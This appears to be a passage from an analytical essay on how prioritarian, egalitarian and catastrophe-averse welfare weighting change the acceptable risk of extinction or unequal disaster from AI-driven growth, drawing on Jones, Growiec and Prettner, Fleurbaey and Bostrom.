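At λ = ½, W equals the average utility of the worse off of two people picked at random. This is close to the strongest aversion to inequality at which a gain for the richest people still raises W. A prioritarian can weight a farmer's loss knowing only the farmer's situation, but an egalitarian also has to know how well off everyone else is.

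The table applies the formulas to pattern B, using full changes in log utility. Pattern A, in which everyone loses 20%, is the comparison.

| Reason for the weight | A poor person's dollar / a rich person's | Pattern B / pattern A | Poor group's share of B's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain dollars) | 1 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Utilitarian | 20 | 1.58 | 54% |
| Prioritarian (γ = 1, z = $500) | 63 | 2.02 | 75% |
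| Egalitarian (λ = ½) | 260 | 1.89 | 74% |

Priority and equality each add to the utilitarian result, but less than the move from dollars to utility does. Analysts can also easily count them twice. Without any priority, η = 1.4 would make a poor person's dollar count 66 times as much as a rich person's, almost the same ratio as log utility combined with γ = 1 gives. An analyst who chose 1.4 partly out of concern for the worse off and then added a prioritarian weight would count that concern twice.

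### Priority and the social cost of carbon

Adler and colleagues calculated the social cost of carbon in RICE, the regional climate model that Dennig and colleagues adapted. They compared the usual utilitarian method, which discounted future welfare at 1% a year, with a prioritarian one that didn't discount it. The prioritarian figure was higher for any η of 0.5 or more, whether the unit was American dollars, African dollars or a blend of all regions, but the ratio between the two figures fell towards 1 as η rose. In American dollars, the prioritarian cost was between $2,000 and $5,100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the utilitarian cost was also large.

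Adler and colleagues both gave priority to the worse off and dropped the discount rate, so their result doesn't show that priority makes climate damage more costly. Dropping the discount rate raises the cost of future damage, while priority tends to lower it when the people who pay now are poorer than the people who would suffer later. In their model, dropping the discount rate had the larger effect. Priority can similarly favour faster AI development if that would help people who are badly off today, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues.

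When a disaster's losses all fall within a few years, giving priority to the worse off mainly affects how losses to rich and poor people are weighed. The prioritarian formula requires everyone to stay above the zero level, which may not hold in a collapse. The problem doesn't arise in RICE because the model assumes that every region keeps growing. If poor people in the three-group world lost 75% of their consumption, they would fall to the zero level of $500, and at γ = 1 the loss would be infinite. Below $500 the formula is undefined. Adler and colleagues suggest that future work should consider damage that stops growth in poorer regions.

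### Priority when the loss is death

Comparing pattern B with extinction requires a zero level that stands for death. Under log utility and the American calibration, that level is about $99 a year. At γ = 1, extinction would be infinitely bad, so a milder γ of 0.5 is more informative.

With γ = 0.5 and a permanent loss, pattern B is 4.8% as bad as extinction, compared with 8.7% for a utilitarian. Priority to the worse off makes pattern B worse relative to pattern A but less bad relative to extinction, because it gives the most weight to a person's last units of utility. A poor person in pattern B goes from 3.0 units a year to 2.5, whereas in extinction everyone, including the rich, loses those last units.

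That calculation treats each year separately and ignores any good years a person had before dying. Many prioritarians instead consider how well a person's whole life goes. If everyone is halfway through life when disaster strikes, death halves their lifetime utility rather than reducing it to zero. The loss from pattern B over the rest of their lives is then 8.1% of the loss from extinction, nearly the utilitarian figure. A planner who gives priority to the worse off has to decide first whether to apply it to single years or whole lives, since that choice affects this comparison more than γ does.

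### The equality that extinction would bring

Extinction ends all inequality among living people, while pattern B increases it, so an egalitarian seems committed to ranking pattern B as worse.

Concern for equality does not make pattern B worse than extinction, as long as equality is one value among several. In the three-group world today, average utility is 4.07 a year and the penalty for inequality at λ = ½ is 0.50, which gives a welfare of 3.57. After pattern B, the average is 3.72 and the penalty 0.57, so welfare is 3.15. After extinction, both the average and the penalty are zero. An egalitarian credits extinction with removing the 0.50 penalty, but it also removes the 4.07 of average utility. Pattern B is 11.8% as bad as extinction on this measure, compared with 8.7% on the utilitarian one, so concern for equality narrows the difference but comes nowhere near reversing the order.

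Pattern B would be worse than extinction only if λ were above about 3.3, more than six times the value in the table. At that level, a gain for anybody outside the poorest group would make the world worse. Above about 4.1, extinction would be better than the world before any disaster. Philosophers raise this kind of result in the levelling-down objection, which is that someone who cares only about equality must welcome a change that harms the better off and helps nobody.

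An egalitarian can also rule out the reversal directly, because extinction is worse for everyone. In pattern B the poorest people still have $1,200 a year and would rather be alive. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) includes a basic requirement that, when outcomes are certain, one is better than another if it is better for every person. Most people would accept this, and it rules out the reversal however much they value equality. If pattern B also killed 150 million people, they would be dead in either case, so a slightly stronger rule (better for some and worse for nobody) would be needed to rule it out. The argument fails only if some survivors' lives are worse than death.

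The puzzle's premise that extinction would leave everyone equal is also doubtful. If a five-year-old and an eighty-year-old die on the same day, their lives have still been very unequal. An egalitarian who compares whole lives would find much inequality remaining after extinction, and no one could be compensated for it.

### Why spreading risk evenly can mean more deaths at once

None of this settles how to compare an unequal disaster that is certain with a chance of extinction. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney examined a simpler version of that problem in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) and showed that a preference for sharing risk evenly conflicts with a preference for avoiding many deaths at once.

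A preference for distributing risk fairly can imply the opposite of an aversion to catastrophe. Suppose Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe. It would be fairer to give each of them an independent 50% risk. The expected number of deaths would still be one, but there would be a 25% chance that nobody dies and a 25% chance that both do. Anyone who prefers this arrangement because it is fairer, and who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, must prefer an even chance of zero or two deaths to one certain death.

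The argument depends on the two risks being independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, say this assumption limits its relevance to real catastrophes, and they extend it to linked risks. If, for example, a single coin toss decided whether Ann or Bob died, they would face equal risks with no chance of both dying. The conflict would disappear, although the outcome would still be unequal. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish fairness in the risks people face from fairness in what happens to them.

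Whether risks are independent matters even more at the scale of the world. If 8 billion people each faced an independent 1% risk of death, almost exactly 80 million would die, and extinction would be practically impossible. A 1% chance of extinction carries the same risk for each person and the same expected number of deaths, but it endangers humanity because everyone would die in the same event.

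Evidence on whether people are averse to catastrophe is mixed. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), most respondents preferred the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of N to an independent risk of 1 in N for each member. This preference counts as catastrophe aversion because it avoids the possibility of several deaths. But Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of various social risks and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Choices about one death or a handful are also a poor guide to what people think about the end of humanity.

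### Fleurbaey's response

Fleurbaey sides with Keeney against concentrating risk on a few people. His method first asks, for each possible outcome, what level of utility would be just as good if everyone had it. He calls this the equally distributed equivalent:

e = g⁻¹(average of g(u))

Here g is a function that rises ever more slowly, as in the prioritarian formula, and g⁻¹ is its inverse. The method then averages e over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Inequality in an outcome lowers e. If an outcome is perfectly equal, e is the utility that everyone has, and the planner treats the risk exactly as each person would.

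The table gives scores for four ways of producing one expected death. Being alive is worth 4, being dead is worth 0, and g is the square root. With no danger, the score would be 4.

| What happens | Chance of 0, 1 and 2 deaths | Average utility | Fleurbaey's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dies for certain | 0%, 100%, 0% | 2 | 1 |
| One coin toss decides which of them dies | 0%, 100%, 0% | 2 | 1 |
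| Each has a separate coin toss | 25%, 50%, 25% | 2 | 1.5 |
| One coin toss decides whether both die | 50%, 0%, 50% | 2 | 2 |

A utilitarian is indifferent between all four. Fleurbaey's method ranks the shared risk as the least bad, because the two people either both live or both die. Under this method, even a 75% chance that both die would be no worse than the certain death of one.

The two top rows have the same score although the coin toss gives Ann a fair chance. Fleurbaey sets that kind of fairness aside by assuming that the utilities already include it. He uses an example from climate change to argue that planners shouldn't look only at people's chances beforehand. Suppose the climate will either help the tropics and harm the far north and south, or do the reverse, and the resulting distribution is much worse either way. If everybody's prospects look acceptable, a planner who equalises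 only prospects will call the change harmless despite knowing that it will end badly. The same problem would arise if an AI disaster were sure to ruin either South Asia or Africa but nobody could predict which.

With Fleurbaey's method, the verdict on a risk can depend on people whom the risk doesn't affect, including the dead. He thinks this drawback is tolerable. In some versions, past generations affect the verdict only when bad luck could leave later people worse off than their ancestors, and he finds caution reasonable in that case. An example would be a gamble on AI growth that might end in a collapse.

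### Shared deaths and future people

The utilitarian planner in Jones's model treats the certain death of 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance of extinction. Jones accepts that the common instinct against equating them could justify taking less risk of extinction. Fleurbaey's method, however, treats the certain deaths as worse. With the square-root function and identical people, they are as bad as a 19% chance of extinction.

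Fleurbaey anticipates the objection that a catastrophe for everyone must be worse. He suspects that it appeals to people because they worry about the generations that would follow, whom his framework already counts as part of the population. That is a fair reply for Ann and Bob, but future generations are a large part of what is at stake in extinction, and counting them changes the answer far more than Fleurbaey's concern for equality does. Suppose nine people are still to be born for each person alive, and extinction leaves them with zero utility. The certain death of 10% of living people then affects only 1% of the whole population, and it is as bad as a 2% chance of extinction, rather than the 19% chance found when only living people are counted.

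Whether to count them is a question of population ethics. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, study it with a climate model in which warming can cause extinction. In their welfare function, the value of a history that ends after N people have lived is

U = N^β × average utility

with utility measured from a threshold level of consumption. At β = 1 the planner maximises the total, and at β = 0 the average. If extinction cut the number of people who ever live to a tenth, and average utility stayed the same, the loss would be 90% at β = 1, 68% at β = 0.5 and nothing at β = 0. A planner who cares only about the average has no reason to regret the missing generations unless they would have been better off than those who did live.

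Concern for large populations favours strict climate policy in their results. Raising inequality aversion (η) reduces the welfare that the present generation loses by paying for prevention, but it also reduces the welfare gained by lowering the risk of extinction. A low η usually favours the strictest policy.

*Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2017) shows that a very small extinction risk can change the decision. With η = 2 and β = 1, and ignoring all other climate damage, adding a one-in-ten-million annual risk of extinction for each degree of warming above 1°C was enough to make limiting warming to 3°C better than doing nothing.

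In *When opposites attract*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues compared 250 limits on total carbon emissions. With η = 2.5 and β = 0.5, the same tiny added risk lowered the best limit from 4,600 to 2,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. When β was above zero, strict limits were best at both low and high values of η. A planner with a low η wants to preserve a large and rich future population, while one with a high η especially dislikes a history that ends early with relatively poor people. At an added risk of one in a thousand, the strictest limit was best for every combination of η and β. At one in ten, a looser limit and more consumption now became best, because future generations would probably never exist.

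These results concern inequality between generations. The model divides consumption equally among everyone alive at the same time, so it can't represent a disaster that hits Mali harder than France. It shows that a higher η doesn't necessarily lower the priority of preventing extinction, even though it makes further increases in consumption worth less.

### Which principles favour which concern

The next table gives the direction in which each principle moves a planner who starts from log utility and counts only people alive today.

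| Principle | Disaster that hits the poor hardest | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Priority, applied year by year | Worse than an equal percentage loss by a wider margin | Gains more weight than the disaster does |
| Priority, applied to whole lives | Worse than an equal percentage loss by a wider margin | Gains slightly more weight than the disaster does |
| Equality of outcomes | Gains weight | Loses a little weight, because inequality ends |
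| Fleurbaey's method for risk | Gains weight, especially if it kills some and spares others | A given chance of it loses weight |
| Aversion to many deaths at once | Loses weight relative to extinction | Gains weight |
| Value placed on future people | Little change if humanity recovers | Gains a great deal of weight |

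## How weighted losses change the acceptable risk for AI-driven growth

A planner who can rank disasters must still decide how much risk to accept for the growth AI might bring. Jones's calculation is the natural starting point, but it covers only extinction. Once survivable disasters are included, the planner must consider how the gains are distributed as well as the losses.

### A gamble with everyone's life

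In the first of Jones's two versions of the choice, each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The planner stops when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is 10. For Americans, that value starts at 6. With log utility, it rises so slowly that the planner continues for 40 years and accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. At η = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, and the planner never switches the AI on, even with log utility. Jones says he made up both annual risks.

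The second version avoids having to guess an annual risk. With probability δ, everyone dies as soon as the AI is switched on. Otherwise, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. The planner compares total expected utility with and without the AI, so the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

This calculation uses log utility and values a year of life at American consumption at 6 units. Jones's assumptions about impatience, births and deaths amount to discounting at 2% a year, so constant consumption would be worth 6 / 0.02 = 300 units. Growth of 2% without AI adds 50 units, and growth of 10% with AI adds 250, for totals of 350 and 550. The planner would therefore accept a risk of up to (550 − 350) / 550, or 36%. Jones reports 35% because he sets η at 1.01, slightly above the log-utility value of 1.

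At η = 2, utility has a ceiling of 7 units a year, and Americans already have 6. Faster growth raises total utility only from 325 to 342, so the threshold for acceptable risk falls to 4.9%. The table gives Jones's thresholds for this case and three others.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
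| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When η is 2 or 3, better health raises the acceptable risk far more than extra wealth does. In Jones's example, medical advances halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The ceiling on utility doesn't limit this benefit, because longer lives add more years at the same level of utility. Someone who might die of cancer or of AI cares about the combined risk.

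Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the highest acceptable extinction risk. Without health gains, this threshold falls towards zero as the discount rate approaches zero, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If the death rate is halved and there is very little discounting, the threshold rises above 90%, because future people would live longer too.

### Why another model gives such low thresholds

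In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Growiec and Prettner consider an AI takeover that either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a 3% discount rate, their planner accepts a 45% chance of extinction with log utility (η = 1), 0.28% at η = 1.5 and about 0.001% at η = 2. (One passage gives the second figure as 0.0028%, a misprint for the proportion 0.0028.) They consider η = 1.5 realistic and conclude that such AI should be almost completely safe before anyone develops it.

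Growiec and Prettner's threshold at η = 2 is less than 1/4,000 of Jones's, although they assume that AI brings much faster growth. Most of the difference comes from how the two papers value a life. Jones chooses the constant in the utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their published thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption at η = 2 and about 430 at η = 1.5.

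With Jones's value of six years and everything else unchanged, the three thresholds become 59%, 16% and 8%. They still fall steeply as η rises, so the general warning holds. But the tiny percentages depend on very high values of life, about 70 times Jones's at η = 1.5 and nearly 8,000 times at η = 2.

The same problem affects their result for delayed extinction. At η = 1.5, their planner would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If a life-year is worth six years of consumption, the minimum delay is 63 years.

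### Adding a disaster that people survive

Suppose that AI might also cause a non-extinction catastrophe, with probability q. Three quantities then matter, all measured in utility and relative to a future without the AI. G is the gain if all goes well, D is the loss in the survivable disaster, and E is the loss in extinction. The planner should accept the AI if

(1 − δ − q) × G ≥ δ × E + q × D

Moving all the terms with a probability to one side gives

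δ × (E + G) + q × (D + G) ≤ G

The total loss from a catastrophe is the harm it does plus the gain from growth that people miss out on, or D + G for a disaster and E + G for extinction. Each percentage point of disaster risk therefore lowers the extinction risk the planner will accept by (D + G) / (E + G) percentage points. If the gain is small, this is roughly D / E, the disaster-to-extinction ratio, which is 8.7% for a permanent pattern B under log utility.

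Suppose that AI would permanently raise everyone's consumption by 10% in the illustrative three-group world. With log utility and no risk of extinction, the planner would accept up to a 21% chance of a permanent pattern B, in which the poor lose 40% of their consumption, the middle group 25% and the rich 13%. A 1% risk of extinction lowers this limit to 12%, and a 2% risk lowers it to below 3%.

The two risks are closer in weight when the gain from AI is very large. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year for everyone, one percentage point of pattern B risk would count about as much as half a point of extinction risk, because missing the faster growth would be a large part of the loss in both cases.

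δ and q should include only the risk that AI adds, because wars and slumps also happen without it. AI might prevent some of them, and subtracting the ones it prevents could make q negative for some kinds of disaster, though nobody has a good estimate.

### How much risk of pattern B is worth taking

With no risk of extinction, the rule simplifies to

q* = G / (G + D)

The next table applies it to a permanent pattern B. In the bottom two rows, growth after the disaster continues at 2% a year, and the discount rate is Jones's 2%.

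| What AI brings if it goes well | Plain dollars | Log utility | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more consumption for everyone | 33% | 21% | 14% |
| 10% more for the rich group only | 20% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Growth of 10% instead of 2%, for everyone | Any risk below 100% | 92% | 54% |
| Growth of 10% instead of 2%, for the rich group only | Any risk below 100% | 59% | 1.4% |

In the top row, the gain is $7.8 trillion a year and the loss is $15.6 trillion, so a planner who weighs every dollar equally would accept a one-in-three chance of disaster. Equity weighting lowers the acceptable chance to about one in five with log utility and one in seven at η = 2. Nobody dies in pattern B, so calculating these figures doesn't require a value for a life and avoids the negative utilities that a high η can produce for poor people.

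Weighting has a much larger effect when only the rich gain. Their 10% gain is worth $4 trillion, about half of the shared gain in dollars. In log utility it is worth only an eighth of the shared gain, because the rich are an eighth of the population, and at η = 2 it is worth little more than a hundredth. The loss stays the same, and most of its weight falls on the poor. Someone who adds up dollars would accept a one-in-five chance of ruining the poor in exchange for making the rich 10% richer, while a planner with η = 2 would accept a chance of about one in 500.

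The effect of weighting depends on the size of the gain because the threshold can't exceed 100%. When everyone gets growth of 10% a year, the gain under log utility is 11 times the loss, so doubling the weight on the loss lowers the threshold only from 92% to 85%. With the shared 10% gain, doubling the weight lowers the threshold from 21% to 12%. Weighting therefore makes the most difference when the gain is modest or few people share it.

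The 92% figure should offer little reassurance, because it assumes that consumption grows by 10% a year forever and that log utility keeps rising with it. At η = 2, even infinite consumption for everyone would justify only a 63% risk of pattern B. Unweighted dollars are a poor basis for this decision because the discounted gain is infinite whenever growth exceeds the discount rate.

Weighting can also raise the acceptable risk. When losses are counted in unweighted dollars, the planner would accept up to a 33% chance of any of the three patterns in return for a shared 10% gain. With log utility, the limit is 30% for pattern A, where everyone loses the same percentage, and 44% for pattern C, where the rich lose most. A crash in AI investment might look like C at first, so equity weighting could justify a higher risk of a crash than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would. Food and energy shocks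 are more likely to resemble B.

These thresholds are sensitive to how long the damage lasts. If pattern B ended after ten years but the 10% gain would have been permanent, the log-utility threshold would rise from 21% to 60%. Deaths lower the threshold, but only slightly at first. If 5% of the poor group also died, it would fall from 21% to 19%.

### Paying to lower the risk

A planner can also spend money to make the AI safer before using it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates the best amount to spend when the size of the risk and the effectiveness of safety spending are uncertain. Across 10 million simulations, with extinction risk between 0% and 2%, the best amount averaged about 8% of GDP, even with no value placed on future generations. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too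 little to reduce it.

Jones's calculation gives everyone the same income, so it can't show who should pay. In the three-group world, cutting the chance of a permanent pattern B by one percentage point prevents an expected loss of $156 billion a year in unweighted dollars. With log utility, the rich group would be justified in spending up to about $1.1 trillion a year on the same reduction, or 2.8% of its consumption. Both figures leave out the AI gains that the disaster would have cancelled. Weighting makes a much stronger case than a dollar total does for rich countries to pay for safety, provided that the spending reduces the risk.

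### Who is likely to gain

The threshold depends more here on whether the gains are shared or narrow than on whether we use log utility or η = 2. For the 10% gain, moving from log utility to η = 2 lowers the threshold by a third, while restricting the gain to the rich lowers it by more than four fifths.

The most hopeful evidence comes from the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), which suggests that AI could give developing countries a century's progress in a decade if governments quickly close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. Generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. The potential benefits are more evenly spread. According to CADE's *World Bank says AI could accelerate development in emerging economies*, about 16.2% of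 jobs in developing economies could benefit meaningfully, compared with 18.7% in richer ones.

However, nl4worldbank's *From predictions to practice* (2026) analysed usage data in March 2026 and found that AI adoption was four times lower in middle-income countries than in high-income ones and had barely started in low-income countries. According to the paper, developing countries could lose some of their comparative advantage if the productivity gains stay in wealthy economies.

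The table uses both kinds of evidence to build rough cases for the three-group world. It assumes that the rich group gains 10% and that the other groups' gains follow either the share of jobs that could benefit or the rate of adoption. Neither measures income, so the thresholds show only how much the choice between them matters.

| Basis for the gains | Rich, middle, poor | Plain dollars | Log utility | η = 2 |
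|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that could benefit | 10%, 8.7%, 8.7% | 32% | 19% | 12% |
| Present adoption | 10%, 2.5%, 0% | 24% | 6.4% | 1.2% |

For the next several years, the second row is probably the better guide, because the benefits in the first row depend on power lines and training that many countries don't yet have. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says that importing AI tools isn't enough, because countries have to adapt them to local languages, institutions and needs. *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports the Bank's concern that inequality in AI could deepen if countries fail to act.

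The first row becomes more plausible over several decades. Mobile phones eventually reached most poor countries, and cheap AI tools could spread along with them. But a planner who relies on that should also account for the years of waiting and the chance that the disaster comes before the gains.

### Extinction and the incomes of those at risk

Equity weighting instead raises the acceptable risk of extinction. For a permanent 10% gain shared by everyone, with extinction as the only danger, the threshold in the three-group world is 1.9% in unweighted dollars and 2.3% with log utility.

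Inequality also raises the acceptable risk for Jones's faster growth. Under log utility, the acceptable risk of extinction would be 36% if everyone had an American income, but it is 44% in the three-group world. This is because a given rate of growth adds the same amount of log utility at every income, while poor people have less utility to lose. Considering only their own gains and losses, the rich would accept a 36% risk, the middle group 43% and the poor 50%. This formalizes Jones's remark that the poorest people would accept more risk.

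The result depends on two assumptions. One is that poor people value a year of life at fewer years of consumption than rich people do. If everyone valued it at six years of their own consumption, all three groups would accept a 36% risk. The other is that the poor get their share of the growth. If only the rich group's income grew faster, the threshold for the whole world would be 9%, and the poor would have no reason to accept any risk.

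Growiec and Prettner leave inequality aversion out of their calculations and say that this makes their warning conservative. That is probably right for a disaster that mainly hurts the poor, but accounting for inequality can raise the acceptable risk of extinction.

### Do the worse off have less to lose?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a broader case for accepting risk. He considers only people who are alive now and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since they will all otherwise die within decades. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if AI defeats ageing. Launching the AI at once then raises average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

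Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. In these models, a fairly short delay is usually best, and his rough advice is to develop the capability quickly and then perhaps pause before full deployment.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier AI launch, because people who are poor, sick or old have less to lose if it goes badly and more to gain if it goes well. Many of them also can't wait for the odds to improve. He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, with more years left to live. He finds that this narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy between rich and poor countries but doesn't close it.

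The argument works reasonably well for extinction, as shown by the thresholds of 36% for the rich and 50% for the poor. A survivable disaster is different because the groups don't all lose everything. Assuming log utility, the next table shows the highest risk that a member of each group would accept for their own sake. Fast growth means 10% a year instead of 2%, and the groups share all the gains.

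| Group | Extinction, fast growth | Pattern B, 10% gain | Pattern B, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 36% | 41% | 97% |
| Middle | 43% | 25% | 93% |
| Poor | 50% | 16% | 89% |

The order reverses with pattern B, because the poor have less utility than the rich and would also lose more of it in this disaster (0.51 units a year, against 0.14 for the rich). Giving the poor priority therefore makes the planner more cautious. With the prioritarian formula of Adler and colleagues (γ = 1 and a zero level of $500), the planner's threshold for the shared 10% gain falls from 21% to 16%.

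The poor also have more reason to wait. Suppose the risk of pattern B is 10% and another year of safety work would lower it to 9%. For a poor person who discounts at 2%, the benefit of the safer launch is nearly nine times the loss from a year's delay. For a rich person, the benefit is about 1.6 times the loss, so both should wait.

Bostrom's conclusion can still hold if the benefits are as large as he hopes and reach poor people. A medical breakthrough that doubled a poor person's remaining years, with no increase in income, would justify up to an 85% risk of pattern B if later years count as much as earlier ones. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether people in places like rural Malawi would get the treatment. Bostrom says which countries would gain most is outside his paper's scope.

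Even for extinction, the acceptable risk threshold depends on how priority to the worse off is defined. Giving more weight to the poor group's interests moves the threshold from 44% towards 50%. But a prioritarian formula also gives less weight to each further gain as a person becomes better off, and AI growth would make everyone much better off. Applied year by year with γ = 0.5, the formula lowers the threshold from 44% to about 23%. The reduction would be smaller if the formula were applied to whole lives, the main subject of Bostrom's discussion.

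### Counting deaths as a probability

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could be interpreted more generally as the expected share of humanity that dies. The two are interchangeable when calculating average life expectancy. If survivors live for 1,400 years, the average is 42 years whether there is a 97% chance that everyone dies or a certainty that 97% of people die.

The substitution makes the model's answer look much worse. Hardly anyone would agree to a treatment that killed 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, even though it would slightly raise average life expectancy. Anyone who cares even a little about future generations has a reason to think the gamble with extinction is worse still, since the 3% who survived the treatment could have children.

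One possible reply is that a shared gamble is better because it avoids inequality between the survivors and the dead. This follows from Fleurbaey's method if only people alive today count. Killing people on purpose may also be wrong in a way that running a risk isn't. Bostrom also says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. But these replies all rely on something that average life expectancy leaves out, so they are also reasons not to use it alone to set an acceptable risk.

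Growiec and Prettner give another reason to treat the risk of individual deaths separately from the risk of extinction. People may be more willing to risk their own death than humanity's, because when individuals die, others can still have children. An expected share of deaths also doesn't show who dies. It would be 10% both for a one-in-ten chance of extinction and for a famine that killed 800 million people, all in poor countries.

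### Whose consent the gamble needs

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that Bostrom compares normal life, long life and death but leaves out worse outcomes. For example, powerful people might make an AI obey them and then use it to dominate everyone else forever. This permanent disempowerment would fall on the same people who supposedly have the least to lose.

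Other readers objected that counting only existing people settles the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend that view as the correct one, though it may be part of a more plausible view.

Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* adds that most people care about more than living a long and pleasant life, and that Bostrom does not address their consent. Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too much, but he wants the informed consent of a solid majority before anyone builds superintelligence. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to rest with a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who may be unusually willing to take such risks.

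A majority could easily reject a gamble that passes a cost-benefit analysis in plain dollars. Suppose the three-group world could accept a shared 10% gain from AI with a 30% chance of pattern B, and everyone voted according to their own log utility. The richest billion people would vote in favour and the other 7 billion against.
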